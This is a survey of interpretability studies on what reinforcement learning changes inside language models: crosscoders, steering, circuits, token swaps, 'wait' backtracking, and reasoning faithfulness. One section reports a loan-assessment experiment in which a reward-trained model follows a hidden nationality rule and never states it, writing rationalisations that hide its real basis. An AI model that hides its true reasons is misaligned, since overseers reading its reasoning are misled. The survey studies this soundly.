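Model diffing compares the internals of two related models. One common tool is the crosscoder, a small separate network that takes in both models' activations on the same text. It describes them with a single list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and reconstructs each model's activations from that list. Each feature has one direction in the original model and another in the trained model. If the sizes of these directions are d_o and d_t, the ratio d_t/(d_o + d_t) is 0.5 for a feature that the models share equally and close to 1 for a feature found almost only in the trained model. A transcoder adapter compares the models' computations rather than their activations. It keeps the original model's multilayer perceptron at each layer and adds a small set of features to account for the difference between that perceptron's output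 and the trained model's. All of an adapter's features therefore describe changes made by training, while most crosscoder features describe what the models share.

Neither tool shows what a feature does, so researchers test this by switching the feature off or by steering the model, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations.

### How well steering can replace training

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to give an original model the skill of its trained version without changing any weights. They used nine pairs of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four of the trained models, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family, were made with reinforcement learning, and another four with distillation, which is supervised training on text that a stronger model wrote. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had supervised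 training and then reinforcement learning.

The method has three steps:

1. A small network sorts the sentences of the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories according to the model's activations. The categories are meant to capture operations such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each category, the researchers find one direction that makes the original model more likely to write what the trained model would write next.
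3. The two models then run side by side on a new problem. Where they predict the same next token, that token goes into the text. Where they disagree, the trained model's activations determine the category, and the original model writes the token with that category's direction added.

The table shows how much of the accuracy gap between the original and trained models this steering closed.

| Trained model | Training | School word problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH500) |
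|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | reinforcement | 83% | 95% |
| ORZ-1.5B | reinforcement | 71% | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | reinforcement | 88% | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | reinforcement | 94% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | distillation | −3% | 6% |
| R1-Distill-32B | distillation | 32% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | both | 29% | 14% |

When a third benchmark is included, steering closed about 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning and about 11% for the distilled and mixed models. On GSM8K, steering raised the score of the largest original model in the reinforcement learning group from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for its trained version. Steering affected only about 5% to 12% of the tokens in that group.

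The choice of direction mattered. On two of the pairs, the full method closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing the category at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the learned directions with random ones of the same size made the original model perform worse than it did without steering.

The result also gives evidence about circuits that read tokens. Suppose the original model could write a carry digit but not use it. The two models would then predict different digits at the next step, and the method would add a direction that might mean "do a calculation". The method has at most 15 directions to choose from, so its choice can't specify which digit to write. The original model can get the digit right only if it already has a circuit that retrieves the carry and adds it, though the added direction may be needed to activate that circuit.

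The original model reached these scores with help from the trained model, which ran beside it throughout and determined where to steer and which direction to use. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has. Their results support this best on the easier problems. On competition problems, the steered 7- and 32-billion-parameter models were missing 40% to 50% of the gain. The rest could come from new circuits, or from changes to existing ones that 15 directions are too few to reproduce.

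Venhoff and colleagues attribute the poor results for distilled models to the source of the training text. A distilled model learns from a teacher's text, which may rely on operations the student lacks, while reinforcement learning trains a model on text it already produces. Steering closed more of the gap in larger distilled models, which fits this explanation if larger models already have more of the teacher's operations. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the search for steering directions could also be at fault.

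### The same data with and without reward

The ORZ and distilled models learned from different data, which could account for part of the contrast. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) removed this difference by training two copies of the same model on the same mathematics data, one with supervised training and one with reinforcement learning. They did this with Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, and used crosscoders to compare each copy with its original.

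Most features had a ratio near 0.5 under both kinds of training, so the copies still shared most of their features with the original. Supervised training led to many features with ratios above 0.8 and some found only in the original model, while reinforcement learning led to few of either kind. A crosscoder fitted jointly to all three models showed the same pattern.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics also raised Qwen3-4B's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, from 20.1% to 50.5%. The original score was no better than guessing. The original model probably had the knowledge to answer many of the questions but failed to give its answers in the way the test required, since training on mathematics problems is unlikely to have added everyday facts.

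To find the features behind such gains, Shi and colleagues took questions that the original model got wrong and the reward-trained model got right. They looked for features that were more active in the reward-trained model at the final token position. Fifty features in the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 in the 7-billion-parameter model were more active on all five non-mathematical benchmarks. Switching them off made the reward-trained models fail on 14% to 46% of these questions. Strengthening them in the original models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the errors.

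These figures need care because the questions were selected so that the trained model could only lose accuracy and the original could only gain it. On a question with four options, an original model that switched at random to another answer would correct a third of its errors. In the 4-billion-parameter model, three of the five gains were between 33% and 38% on benchmarks with mostly four options. Random switching is a less likely explanation for the larger gain of 56% on science questions in the 7-billion-parameter model. A fair estimate of these features' effect would compare changing them with making equally strong changes to random features.

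### Better play from the same information

Some of the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning need not add information comes from Tic-Tac-Toe, a game whose positions can all be enumerated. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play the game, writing some reasoning before each move. Before training, the models chose a best move 0.4% to 8% of the time when made to use the required answer format. After training, they chose one 27% to 76% of the time.

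Nagar and Tan saved the models every 300 steps and tested what information about the board their activations contained. One test mapped the activations in two dimensions and measured how clearly a given property separated the boards along the main axis. In the middle of the best-performing model, separation by whose turn it was fell 17-fold during training, while separation by how far the game had progressed grew 8.5-fold. Separation by strategic situation, such as having to block the opponent, stayed weak throughout.

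The second test used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from the model's activations. Before reinforcement learning, the probes already identified the turn, the stage of the game and whether a board was legal with perfect accuracy. They were less accurate on strategy and symmetry, and training changed their scores by no more than 0.005 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training therefore made some information more prominent without making more information available, at least for the properties that Nagar and Tan tested.

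A patching experiment found that the prominent features in the middle layers did not determine the move. The researchers took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and copied activations at the answer position from one board to the other. With the patch at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the patch and 12 with activations from an unrelated board. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

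So the information that determines the move seems to reach the answer position only after layer 21. Attention must bring it from other positions, possibly in the prompt or in reasoning the model has just written. If it comes from that reasoning, this would help explain how play improved so much while the information at the end of the prompt stayed the same. A simpler explanation is that training improved the later layers' use of information that was there from the start, and the patch can't distinguish between the two.

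### Attention heads that come and go

*Thinking Sparks!* by Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) makes one of the strongest claims that post-training creates new parts in a model, describing attention heads that are "negligible in the base model but become critical after post-training". In the main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, once with supervised training and once with GRPO, and mapped the model's circuits every 100 steps. They counted a head as emergent if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

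Supervised training produced 34 emergent heads and GRPO about 20. Most of the supervised heads persisted. Under GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit, and the number of new ones rose and fell with the reward. Shi and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model at each of five checkpoints. Under supervised training the lists overlapped heavily, while under reinforcement learning lists from consecutive checkpoints had almost nothing in common until late in training.

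If circuits were adapting to each other, we would expect them to keep changing in this way, but the methods used to measure them could also explain the change. A head counts as part of the circuit when its estimated importance passes a fixed cut-off, so a head close to the cut-off can enter or leave the circuit with very little change in what it does. Similarly, small differences could easily reorder the lists of top 50 features, because reinforcement learning produced few features that clearly belonged to the trained model. Shi and colleagues also fitted a new crosscoder at each checkpoint, and separately fitted crosscoders can divide the same activations into different features.

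Another problem with Park and colleagues' comparison to the original model is that they used different text for each model. They mapped each model's circuit on the kind of opening that model tends to write, such as "To determine the molecular…" for the original and "Okay, so I have this problem…" for a reasoning model. A head could therefore appear new even if training had not changed it.

The GRPO heads evidently affected the model's performance even before GRPO training. When Park and colleagues halved the activations of heads from an early GRPO circuit in the original model, its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, fell from 13.3% to 3.3%. The difference is about three problems, so it may be partly noise, but halving negligible heads should have no such effect. The same change raised the score on the easier MATH benchmark from 56% to 63%. Strengthening the heads by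 30% also lowered the AIME score to 3.3% and raised the MATH score to 60.2%.

These tests also do not show that the GRPO heads became critical, because the researchers scaled them in the original model and did not switch them off in the trained one. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly re-optimises existing pathways. Their results fit a change in the importance of existing heads better than the creation of new ones.

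### One feature for tool calls

Tool use is a better place to look for new behaviour, because a model has to write a call in an exact format before another program can act on it. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call tools. On the paper's test prompts, the original model never named an available tool in a call, while the trained model did so 19% of the time.

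One experiment used a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model. Strengthening one of the trained model's reserved features to 32 times its usual contribution raised the rate of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts (95% confidence interval 48 to 82). Strengthening a single feature added at least 35 points at seven of the nine layers tested.

The feature responds to formatting, including the marker that opens a tool call, and strengthening it makes the model write that marker. The feature may therefore help the model both read and write the format. Testing this would require changing the marker after the model has written it and checking whether the rest of the call changes.

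One feature can have such a large effect partly because the method concentrates the differences between the models in the reserved features. With an ordinary crosscoder, the best single feature added 47.5 points, and it took 33 features to add 70. By design, the crosscoder cannot use the reserved features to reconstruct the original model's activations, so their exclusivity to the trained model isn't evidence that the original model lacked anything similar.

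The gain may overstate how much steering improved the model's competence, because a call counted as correct if it named any tool listed in the prompt. In one example, the prompt listed seven tools but contained no user request. Without steering, the model sensibly asked what the user wanted, but with steering it invented a request to split a list into pairs and called the tool for splitting lists, which scored as a success.

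Shportko and colleagues say they measured the tendency to make tool calls and do not claim that the original model wholly lacked the ability. Another of their results supports this caution. When they replaced the trained model's activations with the crosscoders' imperfect reconstructions, its rate of correct calls rose from 19% to 50% on average. A reconstruction should not make a model more capable, so the trained model probably had an ability it often failed to use. The original model's rate also rose, from 0% to 6.8%, although its calls never had the right format. Reinforcement learning may well have built a new detector for the format, but the experiment does not show that it built the ability to choose a tool.

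### The source of "wait"

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "hmm" before they reconsider a step. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) traced this habit in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained by distillation. They also built adapters for QwQ-32B, which had supervised training before reinforcement learning. Neither model isolates the effect of reward, but the study gives an example of how training can change the way a model produces a token.

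Versions of the adapter that averaged 0.1 to 10 active features per token reproduced much of the trained model's behaviour, while a transcoder that models a whole multilayer perceptron typically needs 20 to 200. A language model sorted the adapter's features by the text that activated them. About 48% looked like features found in any language model, 37% responded to technical content such as mathematics or code, and only 9% were related to reasoning habits.

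About 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the adapter, were necessary and sufficient for producing the hesitation words. They worked largely through computations that the original model already performed. Removing them from the adapter shortened responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the reasoning model also shortened its responses but lowered accuracy slightly.

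If later steps had depended heavily on these words, removing the features that produce them should have done more damage. The model may therefore have learned to write many hesitation words that its later computation barely uses. It could also have reconsidered steps in other ways, which accuracy and length don't measure.

The adapter captures only part of what a reader does, because Hu and colleagues kept the trained model's attention heads throughout and modelled only changes in the multilayer perceptrons. Training could therefore have improved the retrieval of earlier tokens without this appearing in the adapter's features. Restoring all the original multilayer perceptrons while keeping the trained attention heads removed most of the reasoning behaviour, so the trained heads were not enough on their own, but they may still have been necessary.

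### Stronger and more varied connections

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) surveyed connections more broadly in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* and found changes throughout the network. They studied four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a model that had already had supervised training and a version of it that was trained further. Two of these versions were trained with GRPO and one with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that also trains on the model's own samples. The fourth was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

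The researchers treated each attention or multilayer perceptron block as a node in a graph. If a block with output O contributes to the input H of a later block, they estimated the importance of the connection as

I = −⟨∇_H L, O⟩,

where L is the model's loss on its own generated text. This approximates how much the loss would change if someone removed the connection. They used problems that both models in a pair solved, and cut the responses to the same length.

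The average connection strength generally rose after GRPO and PPO. In the two pairs with results at the longest cut-off (half the average response length), it rose by 2% to 20%, depending on the model and benchmark. Importance also became more evenly spread across connections and varied more from problem to problem. Some results at shorter cut-offs did not follow these patterns. In the DPO pair, the average strength did not consistently rise.

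Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling. GRPO and PPO repeatedly generate new text from the current model, which could strengthen pathways that a fixed set of answers would never exercise. Fresh samples also let a reader's current behaviour influence the training of a writer. But the study included only one DPO pair, which also differed from the others in its starting model and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sampling.

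The study does not test the strengthened connections by switching them off. Its connection scores depend on the loss gradient as well as the activations, so a connection can score higher because the model has become more sensitive to it, even if its signal is unchanged. Every block existed before training, so a stronger connection between blocks could reflect either reuse of existing circuits or a new circuit inside the blocks.

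### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies seem to conflict largely because they define a new part differently. Park and colleagues call a head new when it passes a cut-off, while Shi and colleagues use a continuous scale on which most features remain shared. A modest increase in a head's importance could make it new by the first definition but leave it close to 0.5 on the second scale. The widespread increases that Zhang and colleagues found are also compatible with the restrained ones that Shi and colleagues found, since many connections can each become slightly stronger without the model gaining many new features.

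Differences in method also explain a disagreement about distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues closed little of the gap by steering, whereas Hu and colleagues found that hesitation relied largely on the original model's computations. Venhoff and colleagues tried to reproduce everything the distilled model had learned with at most 15 directions, while Hu and colleagues used thousands of features for one habit and kept the trained attention heads. A distilled model could easily have many small changes that build on existing computations but that a few fixed directions cannot reproduce.

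What reinforcement learning changes probably also depends on the task. Mathematical text in pretraining data contains many worked steps, so a model already has relevant abilities to reuse. A particular tool-call format may rarely appear in that data, in which case reinforcement learning has to teach it. A specific new feature would therefore be more likely in Shportko and colleagues' model than in the ORZ models, even if they all reused most of their other abilities.

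The evidence on scale is mixed. Steering closed 95% of the gap on competition problems for the smallest ORZ model and 60% for the largest. But training had raised the smallest model's score by only 9 points, compared with 35 for the largest, so the gap left after steering was less than 1 point for the smallest and 14 for the largest. Perhaps large gains require changes that small gains do not. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which GRPO added many more heads to the circuit in Llama-3.2-1B than in Qwen, but they offer a different reason. They suspect that Llama was weaker at mathematics to begin with and so needed broader changes. Under both explanations, how much a model had to learn could matter more than its number of parameters.

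Together, the comparisons suggest that most of the improvement comes from reusing existing circuits, especially on easier mathematics. New circuits could still account for the unexplained part of the larger gains and for improvement on formats that are rare in pretraining data.

### What a single forward pass leaves out

Many of these measurements cover little or none of the text the model generates. Nagar and Tan recorded activations at the last token of the prompt. They say their measurement would miss circuits built "transiently inside the generated reasoning trace" and circuits in the layers they did not sample. Shi and colleagues selected features at a single final token position, and Park and colleagues mapped circuits at the opening of a response.

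In the addition example, the model has not yet written "carry 1" when it reaches the end of the prompt, so neither the circuit that will produce the digit nor the circuit that will use it has run. Reinforcement learning could create both circuits without changing any of the activations measured at that point.

Zhang and colleagues included generated text, but they computed their gradients with the text held fixed, as in teacher forcing, so their scores leave out the effect of writing a different token. The scores also don't separate the effect of a token's identity from that of the cached activations at its position.

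Venhoff, Hu, Shportko and their colleagues let their altered models generate complete responses, so a changed token could influence later steps. But they measured accuracy, length or correct calls. If accuracy rises, the model might be writing more useful tokens, using the same tokens better, or both. Telling these apart would take experiments that swap the written tokens, or methods that trace a circuit over many steps.

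The studies are therefore mainly relevant to whether reinforcement learning creates working pairs of circuits that the pretrained model lacked, and their evidence on this is indirect because none of them identified a pair. They cannot show whether a change in one circuit depended on a change in the other, because none of them followed a writer and its reader across checkpoints and all the interventions were on models that had finished training.

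## Do the generated tokens carry the effect, or do the activations behind them?

Generated tokens often carry the effect themselves. Replacing a few percent of the tokens in a model's answers can reproduce the benefit of reinforcement learning or eliminate it. But some conspicuous tokens matter less than they seem to. Trained models often write "wait" before they change their approach, yet their accuracy stays the same when researchers remove about half of these interruptions. It is also unclear whether a model will keep relying on its text if it can do the task without writing anything out.

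### Cause or symptom

Suppose a model writes "so the total must be even" and then gives an even answer. The sentence may have led the model to that answer. Or the model may have computed the answer earlier, and the same activations may have produced both the sentence and the answer. The text looks the same either way, so researchers have to intervene on the tokens or the activations to tell the two cases apart.

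One method is to replace a token or passage and let the model continue. The text before the replacement stays the same, so any systematic change in what follows must come from the replacement. Resampling is a variation that needs no outside text. Researchers stop the model at a chosen point, generate many continuations, and compare those that begin differently. This works like a randomised experiment because every continuation starts from identical activations and only chance determines the next token.

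Ablation targets the activations rather than the tokens. If switching off the internal signal behind a token removes the token but leaves the answer unchanged, the answer probably didn't depend on the token. Researchers can also stop later positions from attending to a token. This hides both the token's identity and the cached activations at its position, so it can't show which of the two mattered.

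### Changing a few percent of the tokens

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used swaps to measure how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on a small number of token choices. It compared the original Qwen2.5-32B with SimpleRL, a version trained with GRPO, and with a second version trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster.

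The researchers first gave the original and trained models the same text and compared their probabilities for each next token. The probabilities barely differed at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Supervised training changed the probabilities at many more positions.

In the main experiment, called cross-sampling, one model wrote the answer while the other ran alongside it. Wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set threshold, the second model supplied the next token. The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, with 32 answers per problem. The counts below leave out swaps that didn't change the token.

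| Problems | Trained version | Main writer | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | original | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | trained | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | original | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | original | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
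| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | trained | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | original | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | trained | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

In every case, the original model with some of the trained model's tokens roughly matched or beat the trained model. The trained model with some of the original's tokens did about as badly as the original, or worse.

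Meng and colleagues also limited the number of swaps and had the main model finish the answer alone once it reached the limit. Accuracy changed gradually as they raised the limit, and even the first few swaps had a measurable effect. The benefit therefore comes from many small choices spread over an answer rather than from one decisive token.

The trained model's collapse should be interpreted with some caution. Most of the substituted tokens made sense in context, but the trained model would often not have chosen them, and a series of them could disrupt its reasoning whatever they meant. This would help explain why its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell below the original model's own score.

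### Why the swaps say more about writers than readers

The token swaps are good evidence that reinforcement learning improved the circuits that write tokens. Changing the token at a few positions was enough to change the result, and the original model could often continue successfully from the trained model's choices. The exact match that Akgül and colleagues found is less informative, because their design guaranteed it.

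Cross-sampling can hide an improvement in how the trained model reads earlier tokens. If only the trained model could use a written carry, the two models would predict different next digits, and the program would insert the trained model's digit. The experiment would count that digit as one more useful token from the trained model, even though the improvement was in how the model read the carry.

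The kinds of tokens involved suggest that this didn't happen often with arithmetic. Given the same text, the two models mostly agreed on numerals and operators, and their disagreements more often involved function words, words related to reasoning and fragments of equations. This doesn't rule out changes in how the trained model processes plans or doubts. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) ran a more direct test by giving the same complete text to three successive versions of Olmo-3, which used it about equally well.

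Most of the trained models' new choices were also tokens that were already likely under the original model. At positions where the trained and original models clearly differed, the trained model's top token was among the original's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions, and almost none of SimpleRL's, had a probability below 1% in the original. This favours reuse, although Meng and colleagues note that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may matter disproportionately.

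Harder tasks may require more of these promotions. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines small models trained to solve chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often promoted correct moves that had been absent from the model's choices, but it also strengthened more wrong moves.

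Meng and colleagues tried to use their finding to improve training by giving extra weight to the tokens whose probabilities were changing most. This raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 42.5% to 45.1%. But giving extra weight to the tokens whose probabilities were changing least raised it to 44.9%, so the experiment doesn't show that the improvement came from focusing on the tokens that changed most.

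### The circuit behind "wait"

*Backtracking is Decorative* (2026) reports that the internal signal that leads a model to backtrack appears before the model writes "Wait". When the researchers removed this signal, backtracking fell by roughly half, but the models got the right answer just as often. This held across several model families, on mathematics and other kinds of reasoning.

In one model, the researchers mapped a circuit with four parts:

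- a sensor
- an evaluator, which represents whether the reasoning so far is correct
- a gate, which combines the outputs of the sensor and the evaluator
- an actuator, which produces "wait" or a similar word

The base model already had the sensor, evaluator and actuator, and reinforcement learning added the gate. How the gate combines its two inputs depends on the subject. The researchers preregistered their predictions and correctly predicted the direction of the gate's effect in every subject they tested.

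This circuit is a writer, and training formed it by adding a new connection between parts that the base model already had. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) gives a similar account, in which a direction taken from a base model's activations causes backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model. Steering along a few directions did not reproduce the new gate, but changing many directions of the residual stream at once did, so a search for single new features, like those in most model comparisons, could miss it.

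The ablation gives no evidence that later circuits need the word "wait". If reinforcement learning had built the gate because later circuits made good use of that word, removing half of the interruptions should have lowered accuracy, but average accuracy did not change. However, the interruptions that remained could be the useful ones, or the average could have stayed the same because backtracking helped on some problems and hurt on others.

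Reward can reinforce a useless habit because GRPO gives every token in a correct response the same credit. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) reports this in the training of Qwen3-4B-Base. As accuracy rose, the model checked its work more often before reaching the answer, which probably helped, but it also repeated and checked the answer more often afterwards. Similarly, *The termination circuit* reports that when Qwen3-1.7B solves a school-level word problem, it has usually settled on its answer about halfway through its reasoning. The essay traces the decision to stop to a small group of multilayer perceptrons near the end of the network.

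Backtracking is useful on some tasks. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) finds that its value on two number puzzles, CountDown and Sudoku, depends on search depth, model size and training method. Models trained to backtrack also found new and efficient strategies during reinforcement learning. *The Shape of Overthinking* examines 6,000 answers by Qwen3-8B to AIME problems and finds that an isolated early correction is often compatible with a right answer, whereas wrong answers more often contain clusters of late corrections. This is a correlation, and hard problems could cause both the late corrections and the wrong answers.

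### Internal states before "wait"

The activations just before "wait" influence more than whether the model writes that word. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on an 8-billion-parameter distilled reasoning model and its base model. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the probability of "wait", then examined the 50 that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most.

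They steered the model with these features on a problem that asks for three primes that sum to 100. Depending on the feature, the model returned to its first approach, expressed uncertainty, recalled unrelated facts or moved towards a conclusion. Some of the features that made "wait" less likely produced the most varied changes, so looking only for features that promote the word would miss part of the mechanism. Several features that strongly promoted "wait" only made the model repeat it.

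Troitskii and colleagues also steered the first 100 tokens of answers to 100 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. The unsteered model solved 81. With each of three features, it solved between 79 and 84 and wrote 21% to 39% more text. With a fourth, which promotes "wait", it wrote 45% more and solved only 61. The extra text therefore didn't reliably improve accuracy. The model learned by distillation, so these results show how a reasoning model can control such behaviour but not what reward contributes. They agree with the earlier finding by Hu and colleagues that a distilled model could lose most of its hesitation words with little effect on accuracy.

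A model doesn't inherently need to write a word such as "wait" to reconsider an answer. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracks the preferred answer of a model that has a different architecture from an ordinary transformer and reasons through internal states instead of tokens. The model held one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another in 32% of cases. Its accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the others. In 72% of the switches, compared with 25% expected by chance, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar to the question, so the model seems to have been rejecting superficial matches.

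### Tokens that later steps keep consulting

Other tokens have more influence on what follows. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong et al., 2025) identified two kinds of these tokens from attention patterns in Qwen3-4B-Base. Planning tokens begin a new phrase or step, and the model attends further back in the text as it produces them. Anchor tokens, such as those in an important definition or intermediate result, receive attention from many later positions.

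They ranked the attention heads by how far back they look on average, and called the lowest 30% local and the highest 30% global. To find planning tokens, they measured the average distance that local heads look back from position t:

D_t = Σ_s A_local(t, s) · min(t − s, W).

Here A_local(t, s) is the average share of attention that the local heads at position t give to position s, and W is a cap on the distance. Suppose W is 10. A token in the middle of a phrase might give 90% of its attention to the previous token and 10% to one 50 places back. Its score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. A token that opens a phrase and splits its attention equally between those two distances scores 5.5. The measure for an anchor token is the average attention that global heads give it from a range of later positions.

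Planning tokens often come just before an anchor token or are anchors themselves. The model is also typically less certain about its next token at these points than when it can complete a familiar phrase from the last few words.

A token may receive high attention even if its identity doesn't matter, so Li and colleagues forced the model to write each of its most likely alternatives at a chosen position and then continue. On 70 mathematics problems, changing an anchor token altered the wording of the rest of the answer more than changing a token that received little later attention. The text before the change was the same, so the choice of token must have caused the difference. But they measured overlap in wording, so the wording could change a lot and still lead to the same final answer.

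Qwen3-4B-Base is a pretrained model, so the pattern existed before any reinforcement learning. Training that gave planning and anchor tokens more credit improved accuracy on several reasoning benchmarks. Anchor tokens may therefore be good places to look for co-evolution, although any improvement there could also come from reusing a reader that already existed.

### A few sentences matter much more than the rest

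Resampling measures influence on the final answer directly. *Thought Branches* (2025) defines the importance of a sentence S as

I(S) = D_KL( p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ).

The researchers keep the text before a sentence, generate many continuations, and use those in which the replacement sentence differs in meaning from the original. If the model is right 80% of the time with the original sentence and 40% of the time with a replacement, the original sentence's importance is 0.38. If the model is still right 78% of the time with a replacement, the importance is about 0.001.

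Its predecessor, *Thought Anchors* (2025), found that sentences that make plans or deal with uncertainty usually matter more than those that carry out a calculation or recall a fact. The pattern appeared in two distilled models, with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters. This is likely because a plan leaves several possibilities open, while a calculation has one right result that the model can work out again.

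The effects of single tokens can be just as uneven. In informal tests that resampled a Qwen reasoning model 20 times at every token, the model's success rate on an anatomy question rose from about 30% to about 80% once it had written the relevant fact. The first word of that fact had only a 14% chance of appearing. The model evidently knew the fact but often failed to use it unless that word came up. The example was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how often a sampled token has such a large effect.

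A sentence can have low measured importance even if later steps use it, because models often write a removed idea again a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* therefore includes a second measure, which uses only continuations where the idea never returns. Blocking attention partly avoids this problem because it keeps the text fixed, but *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that the usual version blocks one sentence at a time. If two sentences contain the same information, blocking either one may have little effect.

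Dalton found this kind of redundancy in long addition. In the version of Olmo-3 trained by reinforcement learning, hiding a statement that used a carry disrupted the relevant digit little more than hiding a random statement. Hiding both that statement and the one that computed the carry disrupted the digit significantly more than hiding a random pair. The model could apparently recover the carry from either statement. But hiding both also disturbed other digits, so the loss of the carry may not explain the whole effect.

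### Would longer training remove the reliance on text?

A model may rely on its text only because training stopped early. This objection arose in the discussion of *Do models say what they learn?*, an online report on training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to assess loan applications. The model had to write its reasoning and then a recommendation. The reward followed a hidden rule to approve every Canadian and reject every American.

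The model learned the rule within about 150 steps and followed it 99.5% of the time, but it never gave nationality as a reason. Instead, its reasoning favoured the decision the rule required, describing a $1,090 deficit as a minor concern for a Canadian and as a financial strain for an otherwise identical American.

The researchers then took 1,200 answers that didn't mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, and kept the reasoning fixed. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. This is unusually clear evidence that the tokens carry the effect, because the model recomputes all the cached activations when it reads the old reasoning after the new prompt. Those activations can reflect the new nationality, but the words were generated with the old nationality in the prompt, and in most cases they determined the recommendation.

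A commenter objected that the model probably decides from nationality at the start and then writes excuses for its decision. The model then relies on the excuses as a record of that decision, because a whole paragraph is easier to attend to than one word in the prompt. On this view, it does so only because training stopped when it did. With longer training, more varied tasks or more noise, the model should learn to use the nationality directly, because any badly worded excuse could mislead it.

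The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes a follow-up test on the same model. When forced to answer without reasoning, the model followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that asked only for a recommendation. It had therefore learned a direct route from nationality to the decision, even though the text usually determined the decision when the two conflicted. The essay argues that reinforcement learning preserves text that accompanied success, whether or not the text contributed to it. It attributes the lower accuracy to the unfamiliar format, but the model may also have needed the text in some cases.

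Longer training alone might change little, because bypassing the text earns more reward only to the extent that it improves the model's success rate. If the loan model's text leads to the right decision 99% of the time, bypassing it could improve accuracy by at most one percentage point.

Researchers could test the objection by repeating the nationality swap at many checkpoints during a much longer run. If the objection is right, the share of unchanged recommendations should fall from 85%. The commenter also proposed starting two answers that differ only in nationality, exchanging their reasoning at a random point, and continuing to train on the results. If half of the training answers contained exchanged reasoning, the text would be right only about half the time, and the advantage of a perfect direct route would rise from 1 point to about 50. This would test whether a model can learn to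 ignore unreliable text, but not whether it would do so in ordinary training.

The researchers tried a simpler version without further training. When they let the model add to the fixed reasoning, the share of unchanged recommendations fell from 85% to 75%. In one case, the model added that the applicant's income was relatively high and reversed its decision. When they kept only the first half of the reasoning, about 37% of recommendations stayed the same. The influence of nationality therefore seems to build up over the whole text rather than depend on one early word.

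### Evidence from other tasks

Later results support the objection for some tasks but not for others. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at each token and measured how much the probability of its final answer differed from the probability after the full reasoning. The average difference is close to zero if the model has effectively chosen its answer before it starts to reason. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks with reward for correct answers, the average difference fell on 19 of them.

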